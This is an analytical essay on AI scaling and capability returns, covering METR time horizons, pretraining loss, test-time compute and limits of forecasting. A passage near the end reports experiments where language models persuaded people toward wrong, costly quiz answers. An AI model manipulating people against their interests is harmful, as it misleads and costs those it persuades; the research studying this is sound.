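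The NanoGPT speedrun gives a cleaner measurement because it holds the target and the hardware fixed. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set loss on eight H100 chips as fast as they can. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, uses the speedrun as a test case. The training time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes about two years later, a 33-fold speedup. Part of the speedup came from keeping the chips busier, which shortens training without reducing the number of calculations. Techniques that work on a small model may also fail on a large one, though at least one advance from the speedrun, the Muon optimizer, has been used to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

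The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's rough estimate that each one-percent speedup took people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours. None of this gain came directly from compute, so crediting it to compute would overstate the returns to compute.

The fourfold yearly growth in training compute hasn't held for every developer either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it. Another hundredfold step would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and the company had found cheaper ways to improve its models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's figures, says Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than $10^{26}$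 calculations. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ in Ord's figures, so these models used less than five times as much, while three years of fourfold growth would have meant 64 times as much. The largest Claude models may have used more, but most of the improvement in the others must have come from something other than larger training runs.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. It measured all of them on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The 2026 model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76.

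*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under a power law, steady growth in effective compute should make the yearly fall shrink, so steady growth would not explain the faster fall.

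The record can't show what changed, because it plots loss against release date and gives no compute. A rough comparison suggests that the slow years need explaining as much as the fast ones. If effective compute had grown twelvefold a year and the 2020 exponent had applied to this code, with no floor on loss, loss would have fallen about 12% a year. Instead, it fell about 2% a year until early 2026 and has since fallen about 17% a year. OpenAI's progress seems to have been well below its own trend before it rose above it.

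That fits the explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw treats this as the default hypothesis. OpenAI similarly gives most of the credit to long-term investment in research and compute and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

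Some of the shape could come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the held-out dataset is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published numbers may not be adjusted for this. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and an average loss of 0.90 per token. If a new scheme splits the same passage into 95 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of about 0.95 per token. An uncorrected change would hide real progress in the slow years and make the later acceleration look sharper. Measuring loss per byte of text would avoid the problem.

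OpenAI doesn't know where the loss floor is, which is a larger obstacle to converting the fall in loss into an amount of compute. With Lu's exponent of 0.063, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes 17 times the effective compute if the floor is 0, and about 1,400 times if the floor is 0.5.

The record shows that pretraining could still produce gains after the flat years, so anyone who took those years as proof that it couldn't was wrong. It doesn't show that returns to compute have improved. To test that, a developer would have to train models of several sizes with the old methods and again with the new ones, then plot loss against compute on logarithmic scales for each set. Returns have improved if the new curve is steeper than the old one. If it is lower but has the same slope, the new methods save a constant share of the compute, and each further gain still requires the same proportional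 increase in compute as before.

### When loss and capability part company

Loss is also an incomplete guide to capability. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
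| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which uses compute that pretraining curves don't include. GPT-4.5, a larger model without o1's reasoning training, gained 10 points over GPT-4o from better pretraining. Three successive Sonnet models from Anthropic also improved with almost the same loss, scoring 130, 133 and 140.

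Pretraining loss and the capability index have also improved at different rates over time. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a gap of almost three years. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index, across all developers, rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a set of coding problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of work.

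In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but the capability indices stayed on theirs. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests this happened because models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, which pretraining loss doesn't capture. So far this is only a hypothesis.

The index can accelerate even if both kinds of training have diminishing returns, because a developer whose gains from one method are shrinking can start using another that still yields large gains. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. On this reading, both speedups came from switching to large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic did later. If so, another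 speedup at either company would require another new method.

### Compute spent on reasoning

A trained model can also use more compute while it works on a problem, by writing out longer reasoning or trying more answers. Oliver Sourbut has asked under what conditions this could produce better than logarithmic returns.

The simplest method is to generate $n$ independent proposals and keep the best. Suppose the model can always tell which is best. Let $q$ be the quality of a proposal and $M(t)$ the average of $e^{tq}$ for some positive number $t$. The largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum, so the average of $e^{tq}$ for the best proposal is at most $nM(t)$. It follows that

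$$\text{average quality of the best} \le \frac{\ln n + \ln M(t)}{t}$$

The number of proposals, $n$, appears only inside a logarithm. If quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, choosing the best $t$ gives an even lower limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

The proof fails if $M(t)$ is infinite, which happens when exceptionally good proposals are common enough. Take a distribution in which every proposal scores at least 1, a quarter score above 2 and one in a hundred scores above 10. The best of $n$ then improves roughly with the square root of $n$:

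| Proposals | Best of a normal distribution, in standard deviations above average | Best of the heavy-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 177 |

Heavy tails help only if the model can identify an exceptional proposal without trying it out. Mathematics meets this condition unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof, while a business plan is much harder to check.

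When each step of reasoning builds on the last, the limit on independent proposals no longer applies, but other limits often do. In a search through possible plans, as in chess, each further step of depth multiplies the number of branches. Good judgment about which branches to ignore might cut the options at each step from ten to three, but the compute required still triples with every step, so if each step adds the same gain, returns are still logarithmic. Returns can be better than that only if the gains grow with depth or the search grows more slowly than exponentially. Forecasting a chaotic system such as the weather has a similar limit, because each extra day of warning requires starting measurements that are more precise by a fixed factor, and more thinking can't make up for missing data.

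Better training can raise the quality of a model's average proposal, improve its judgment of which proposal is best, and help it cut more useless branches. The straight line in OpenAI's chart of o1's answering compute shows the returns for one model on one contest, so we can't infer from it how much the next model would gain from the same amount of thinking.

### Tenfold compute in human standard deviations

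Test scores have ceilings and loss has an unknown floor, so some researchers measure models against the spread of human ability. One standard deviation above the median puts a person at the 84th percentile, two at the 98th and three at the 99.9th. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute could improve a model by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession, along with allowing three times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed. Greenblatt calls the argument speculative and puts "huge error bars" on the 1.2 figure.

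The claim about compute and capability rests on several comparisons that give different results. GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, beat it by 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations on exams such as the SAT, the LSAT and AP calculus. On programming and mathematics contests, o1 beat an early version of itself by about one standard deviation, and o3 beat o1 by about as much. Results from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself, suggest a gain of 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute.

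Comparing human brains suggests an even larger gain in capability from a tenfold increase in compute. A person one standard deviation above average in brain size has a brain about 12% larger and an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. A tenfold increase in brain size takes about 20 steps of 12%, which would raise IQ by about 6 standard deviations. If training compute grows with the square of brain size, because a larger model also needs more data, a tenfold increase in compute would raise IQ by about 3 standard deviations. People with larger brains may also differ in other ways, such as having fewer harmful mutations, so part of the effect may not come from size.

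A standard deviation on the IQ scale is 15 points, so 1.2 standard deviations is 18 points. That is below the 25 to 100 points that *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* gives for a tenfold increase, but 3 to 6 standard deviations, or 45 to 90 points, is within that range. The comparison is loose because Greenblatt's figure is for people in one profession, while the IQ scale covers the whole population.

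The comparisons also mix kinds of compute. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 came largely from pretraining. The tenfold steps from o1-preview to o3 were in reinforcement learning compute, and pretraining loss barely changed from o1 to o3. "One standard deviation per tenfold increase" therefore averages the returns to two inputs, and a developer who increased only one of them tenfold might gain much less.

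The standard-deviation model assumes a log-linear relationship, since each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a constant number of standard deviations. The same gain in standard deviations is a larger gain in rank at higher levels. Going from 2 to 3.2 standard deviations above the median takes someone from the top 1 in 44 to the top 1 in 1,500, about 33 times as rare, while going from 4 to 5.2 makes them over 300 times as rare. Greenblatt also considers a model in which each tenfold increase improves a system's rank by a constant factor of 20. That model may fit better near the top of the human range, but Greenblatt thinks it predicts overly slow progress beyond that range. If effective compute keeps growing at an estimated 15-fold a year, the standard-deviation model implies about 1.4 standard deviations of progress a year.

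### Checking a claim about compute

GPT-4.5 is an example of how to check a claim about returns to compute. When it was released in February 2025, many people took its lukewarm reception as proof that scaling had stopped working. OpenAI reportedly thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

The claim could be about compute used for pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. GPT-4.5 tested pretraining, while o1 had just shown large gains from the other two. Someone making a claim about compute in general would have to account for all three, and specify whether they meant calculations, money or effective compute.

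The verdict also depends on the measure. GPT-4.5 looks like a failure if judged by its coding, which disappointed people, but its loss was lower than GPT-4o's and its capability index was 10 points higher.

A single new model covers too small a range of compute to distinguish a flattening curve from one weak result. Ord's millionfold increase in compute covers a much larger range, but it ended with models that were tiny by current standards. Estimates of capability in human standard deviations become unreliable above the level of the best human, because there is nobody left to compare with.

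Finally, the gap between two models can't measure returns to compute if they differ in method as well as size. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.6 Sonnet came from different companies with different data and training, so Sonnet's better coding, despite its smaller size, was evidence about methods. Models that one developer trained in the same way at several sizes provide evidence about compute.

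## Testing the claim about capability and task success

Suppose a developer trains one kind of model at five sizes, and each is more capable than the one before by the same amount. Whether the gains in task success shrink from one model to the next depends mostly on the task. Extra capability affects success very differently when the task is adding two numbers, running a week-long software project, working on an unsolved conjecture or forecasting the weather. People who argue about limits tend to pick one of these tasks and treat it as typical.

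### One fixed task

Exam designers use item response theory to relate ability to success. The theory gives each person an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$ on the same scale, and puts the chance of a correct answer at

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

This formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve. The slope $a$ sets how steep the curve is in the middle. Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. The Elo formula for a chess game gives the same curve, with the opponent's rating in place of the difficulty.

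With a slope of 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Starting from 5%, successive units raise the success rate to 12%, 27% and 50%, then to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. For a single task, then, returns to capability increase below a 50% success rate and diminish above it.

A test's score is the average of its questions' curves. Once a model's ability is well above the difficulty of the hardest question, every curve is flat, so the score barely changes no matter how fast the model is still improving. It stays near 100%, or a little lower if the answer key contains mistakes.

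### Ceilings of the test and ceilings of the task

A flat score near the top could also mean that the task allows nothing better. More intelligence can't improve the play of someone who never makes a mistake at tic-tac-toe. The simplest way to check is to add harder questions of the same kind. If models that tied at 98% on the old questions now get clearly different scores, their scores were flat because the old questions were too easy, not because the task allowed nothing better.

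It also helps to read the remaining failures to see why they happened. A model may fail a question because the answer key is wrong, because the question is hard, or because nobody could answer it from the information provided. Only the last reason suggests that the task itself has a ceiling.

A test also measures the strongest models imprecisely when it has few questions they fail. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR's evaluators need tasks a model fails as well as tasks it solves, because the failures put an upper bound on its ability. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated that the model had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as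 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to distinguish a modest improvement from an enormous one.

### How small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

Long tasks respond to capability quite differently. Suppose a task has $H$ steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$ regardless of what happened before, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of getting every step right is $p$ multiplied by itself $H$ times. To find the length at which the model succeeds with some chosen probability $s$, set

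$$p^H = s$$

and take logarithms of both sides, which gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, or

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

This $H$ is the horizon length. The usual choice for $s$ is 0.5, but a user who can't tolerate failures might want 0.99.

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | none |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
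| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% adds 62 steps to the 50% horizon. Raising it from 99% to 99.9%, a gain one-tenth as large, adds 624. When errors are rare, $\ln p \approx -(1-p)$, so the 50% horizon is about $0.69/(1-p)$, and halving the error rate roughly doubles it. Requiring a 99% chance of success on the whole task, rather than 50%, makes the horizon about 69 times shorter, but halving the error rate still roughly doubles it.

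The horizon formula can also be combined with the logistic curve. In the next table, the curve has a slope of 1, and a model's ability rises in equal increments above the difficulty of a single step.

| Ability above the step's difficulty | Success at one step | Success at a 100-step task | 50% horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | almost 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | almost 0% | 5 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 16% | 38 |
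| 6 | 99.75% | 78% | 280 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 2,070 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.5% | 15,300 |

Single-step success shows diminishing returns throughout the table, while the horizon eventually grows about sevenfold with every row. The model rarely completes the 100-step task until it is already very good at single steps. Its success rate then rises quite suddenly before levelling off near a ceiling, as it would on any fixed task. The argument that long tasks escape diminishing returns therefore works only if the tasks are allowed to get longer.

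Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. For the horizon to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. The gains in accuracy shrink with each doubling, so someone who saw only the accuracies would think progress was slowing.

### Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment

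Sinha and colleagues tested how long real models can keep going when told what to do. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one or more of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure comes from carrying out the plan incorrectly.

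The first experiment used open models from two families, Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 with 4 to 27 billion. Each model received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would give a horizon of 15, so the model must have become less accurate over the run.

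Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even though their extra knowledge couldn't help here, and the gains didn't seem to diminish with size. Sinha and colleagues didn't fit a scaling law, though, because they had at most four model sizes per family. Having a smaller model answer many times and taking the majority answer barely helped. When tested on the parts of the task separately, models looked up numbers and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of a total.

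Accuracy might have fallen over time because long conversations are harder to handle whatever they contain, or because a model's own mistakes lead it to make more. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still somewhat below its starting level, but this loss almost disappeared in the largest models, which had over 200 billion parameters. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell further, and size didn't help. They call this effect self-conditioning. It possibly occurs because these models learned to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error.

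Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't have this problem. The accuracy of the Qwen3 models in thinking mode held steady at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training made them aim for the right answer instead of the likely one, or because they no longer saw their earlier reasoning. Deleting old turns also helped models that didn't reason, but that works only for tasks where a model needs only the latest total. Telling models to check their earlier answers had mixed results because the checks used up space in the conversation and the models made mistakes in them.

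The final experiment measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, couldn't get beyond six. The leading reasoning models of 2025 did far better:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Constant accuracy per step that would give this result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
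| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

If each model's accuracy were constant, a difference in accuracy of less than 0.2 percentage points would produce an 18-fold difference in length. A model could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel instead of step by step, so the researchers repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is harder to shortcut, and found a similar pattern.

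Keeping a running sum is much simpler than real work. Sinha and colleagues describe success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Those tasks may have many correct plans, and the choice of plan affects how many steps remain. They also looked for self-conditioning in records of AI agents (models that work through a task on their own, using tools) that had failed at more realistic tasks. They estimate that something like it occurred in 48% of failures in a simulated household, 33% in an online shop and 20% on a set of research questions.

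### Where real agents depart from the formula

The horizon formula assumes that accuracy is constant, which self-conditioning violates, and that errors are never repaired. An agent that notices and fixes nine errors out of ten has a tenth as many that matter, so its horizon is ten times as long as the formula predicts from its raw accuracy. Errors are easier to repair in software because running a program exposes many of them, but an agent that sends a wrong payment may not be able to undo it.

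The assumption of independence also fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the length at which it succeeded half the time. The agent always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Many failures that look random therefore occur because the system can't do those particular tasks.

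This changes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Under the formula, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Squaring that predicts 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the agents completed 35%. The two groups of tasks may differ in more than length, but a chain of independent steps is a poor description of this work.

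However, a single step that a system can't do reliably can limit the success of a whole project. If a project has 100 steps that an agent gets right 99.99% of the time each and one that it gets right 30% of the time, the project succeeds about 30% of the time. Making the agent more reliable at the easy steps would barely raise that rate.

### METR's time horizon in late 2026

METR's method doesn't count steps. It measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, as Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first proposed. METR has professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, lets each AI agent try the same tasks several times, and fits a logistic curve:

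$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $\alpha$ reflects the agent's ability, and $\beta$ sets how much harder a task gets when its length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half, which is $t = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

Many people misread a 12-hour horizon as meaning that an agent works for 12 hours, but agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A long task in this sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals the next fault, than solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row. Under METR's rules, those problems count as one-hour tasks because a thousand people could divide them up.

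GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR (2026) put the doubling time between 2019 and 2025 at around seven months. But by May 2026 the tasks could no longer measure the best models well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months.

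Models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so this gap may come more from training than from any limit in the tasks themselves.

The older measurements have weaknesses that matter for arguments about returns. Of the 228 tasks behind them, 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the others. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that fixing one mistake in the statistical model had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Errors in the human times might inflate the best models' 50% horizons by more than that. METR suggested a correction of about 30% but couldn't rule out anything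 from 0 to 60%.

The choice of tasks affects the results more than any of these corrections. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. It estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's pay did not correlate with whether models could do it, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer.

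Nguyen and Fithian tested whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI systems. They let the data determine the shape of the relationship and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a 30-minute task was barely harder for AI systems than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold rise. Nguyen and Fithian caution that there might be other flat or steep stretches among longer tasks.

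Horizons that grow exponentially over the years don't settle the claim about capability and task success, because calendar time doesn't measure capability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability on an item response scale, and after rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to the logarithm of METR's horizon. If capability is measured on that scale, the horizon grows exponentially with capability by definition. Testing the claim requires a separate measure of capability, such as pretraining loss, or at least a set of models ranked without using the same tasks.

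There is also dispute over how far these results apply to ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks can all be scored by a computer, never require agents to deal with anyone else, and rarely penalize mistakes or limit resources. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with OpenAI's internal records and argues that the length of real tasks agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

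Agents do handle much longer tasks in METR's tests than in OpenAI's. In October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, months after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours on METR's tasks. The growth rates are harder to compare. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the task length they could handle at a fixed success rate more than doubled in seven months. A four-month doubling time would mean a 3.4-fold increase over the same period. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of office work, but OpenAI's figures show that agents are completing longer real tasks too.

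### Harder problems and OpenAI's mathematics release

In many fields, extra capability is interesting because it brings new problems within reach. How many depends on how the problems are distributed by difficulty. If each level of difficulty contains as many problems as the level below, equal gains in capability bring equal numbers of new problems within reach. Returns increase if each level contains twice as many problems as the one below, and diminish if it contains half as many. The logistic curve for any single problem is the same in all three cases.

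On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the model solved or made progress on 372 of them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and that OpenAI expanded its evaluations once its existing mathematics benchmarks were saturated.

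The results OpenAI reported include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and an answer to the free group factor problem, which dates from the 1940s. Scores on the old benchmarks had leveled off near the maximum, while the same kind of progress had only begun to show on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

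Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, which is only a rough success rate. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the model may have solved others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen more. About 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and mathematicians have to check the rest.

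If success across the whole collection followed a logistic curve with a slope of 1, one more unit of capability would raise the number of solved problems from 372 to about 870, and another would raise it to about 1,700. Nobody knows whether it does, because the release shows only what one model could do at one time, and measuring returns takes at least two models. OpenAI could give an older and a newer model the same 4,000 problems, with the same computing power for each, and count how many more the newer one solves. Even this collection would eventually run out of unsolved problems, but mathematicians can pose new ones, and solutions often suggest them.

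### Forecasting a chaotic system

Some tasks do have limits that better tests can't remove. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting state grows exponentially. If the error begins at $\delta_0$ and grows at rate $\lambda$, then after a time $t$ it is $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance $\Delta$, which happens at

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

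Say the error doubles every two days and the forecast is useful until the error is 32 units.

| Error in the starting measurements | Usable forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10 days |
| 0.1 | 16.6 days |
| 0.01 | 23.3 days |
| 0.001 | 29.9 days |

Forecast time is log-linear in precision. It has no ceiling in this formula, but a thousandfold improvement merely triples it.

The real atmosphere may be harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as gusts, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as storms. Each finer level of measurement then extends the forecast by less than the last, and the total forecast range can stay finite even with almost perfect instruments. Estimates of that limit for daily weather are often around two weeks.

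Intelligence can help a forecaster build a better model of the physics, but only until the model uses nearly all the information in the measurements. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists prediction in chaotic domains among the things that might defeat even an optimal reasoner. Such a reasoner would also need experiments to learn about the world and could still lose an unbalanced game, as a perfect chess player might after giving up a queen. These limits apply to the task as stated, and a city that can't forecast a storm a month ahead can still reduce flooding by building better drains.

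### Are people already near the limit?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger claim in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think there are relatively few real-world cognitive tasks at which AI could outperform people by as much as it does in chess. In many others, they argue, people already perform close to the limit set by irreducible error, the uncertainty that no forecaster or persuader can remove. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

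For forecasts, the idea of irreducible error has an exact form. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's probability is $q$ given everything a forecaster could find out, and the forecaster says $f$, the average score is

$$q(1-q) + (f-q)^2$$

The forecaster controls only the second part. With $q$ at 70%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, which is the floor, and one who says 60% scores 0.22. Near the floor, even a large gain in skill hardly changes the score. But the floor depends on the available information. If a forecaster finds evidence that moves the probability from 70% to 95%, the floor drops to about 0.05, so skill at finding information can lower a limit that looks fixed.

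Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have good reason to say that a limit exists. Their prediction also requires trained people to be near that limit, which a comparison with AI can't show if the people win. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best language model in October 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had 0.081. Lower scores are better, so people were ahead, but the result doesn't show how far below 0.081 the lowest achievable score is. If people are near it, AI scores should level off as they approach the superforecasters' score. If AI systems beat superforecasters by a clear margin on geopolitical questions, the prediction is wrong.

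The evidence on persuasion is less favorable to the claim. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people took a quiz for money while either a language model or another person tried to steer their answers. The model persuaded more often than the human persuaders, who earned a bonus for success, including when it was pushing wrong answers that cost the quiz takers money. But the human persuaders had no special training, and the quiz takers had little money at stake. In a 2025 study of political persuasion with nearly 77,000 participants, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model to persuade could make it up to 51% more persuasive. So the models hadn't reached a ceiling before that training, though changing a political opinion is easier than getting someone to act against their own interests. Neither study rules out a limit close to the skill of the best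 trained people, but both make it risky to assume one.

### Sorting the tasks in an argument

Which kind of task an argument is about depends first on whether any system, however capable, could succeed every time with the information and moves available to it. If none could, the task has a real ceiling, and the argument needs evidence of how close people or current systems are to it. If one could, the next question is what a better system could do that one already succeeding every time could not.

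| What a better system could still do | Kind of task | What more capability adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One fixed task | Growing gains up to about 50% success, then shrinking ones up to 100% |
| The same kind of work for longer | Long tasks | A longer horizon, which can multiply with each equal gain in capability |
| Problems that nobody could solve before | A spread of difficulties | As many new problems as there are at the next level of difficulty |

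Models already answer 98% of the questions on a medical exam, but this doesn't show that smarter models would add little to medicine. The exam is a fixed task with little room left for improvement. Medicine also includes managing a patient's treatment over several years, where one missed drug interaction can undo the rest, finding the causes of diseases that nobody yet understands, and predicting how long a particular patient will live. The exam score isn't evidence about how much smarter models would improve any of these, though predictions of survival may well be close to a ceiling.

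## Testing the claim about task success and real-world power

Suppose an AI system managed long courses of treatment without ever missing a drug interaction. We couldn't tell from that record how much longer patients lived, how much the system's owner earned or whether rival companies went out of business. The same improvement in task success can change each of these real-world effects by a different amount.

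### What to count as power

Most arguments about AI use money, the rate of research progress, economic output or victory in a contest as a stand-in for power. Whether returns diminish can depend on the stand-in chosen. For example, a drug company's AI might get better at picking candidates, raising the share that succeed in trials from 10% to 20% and then to 30%. A rival runs trials at the same pace and succeeds 15% of the time.

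| Share of candidates that succeed | New drugs per 100 trials | Chance of beating the rival to a given cure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 40% |
| 20% | 20 | 57% |
| 30% | 30 | 67% |

The number of new drugs rises steadily. The company's chance of winning the race is its success rate divided by the combined rate of both companies, so the first improvement raises that chance by 17 percentage points and the second by 10. If the company needs 15 successes per 100 trials to cover its costs, the first improvement saves it from bankruptcy and the second makes no difference to its survival. If all the drugs treat the same disease, patients probably gain less from the thirtieth than from the tenth.

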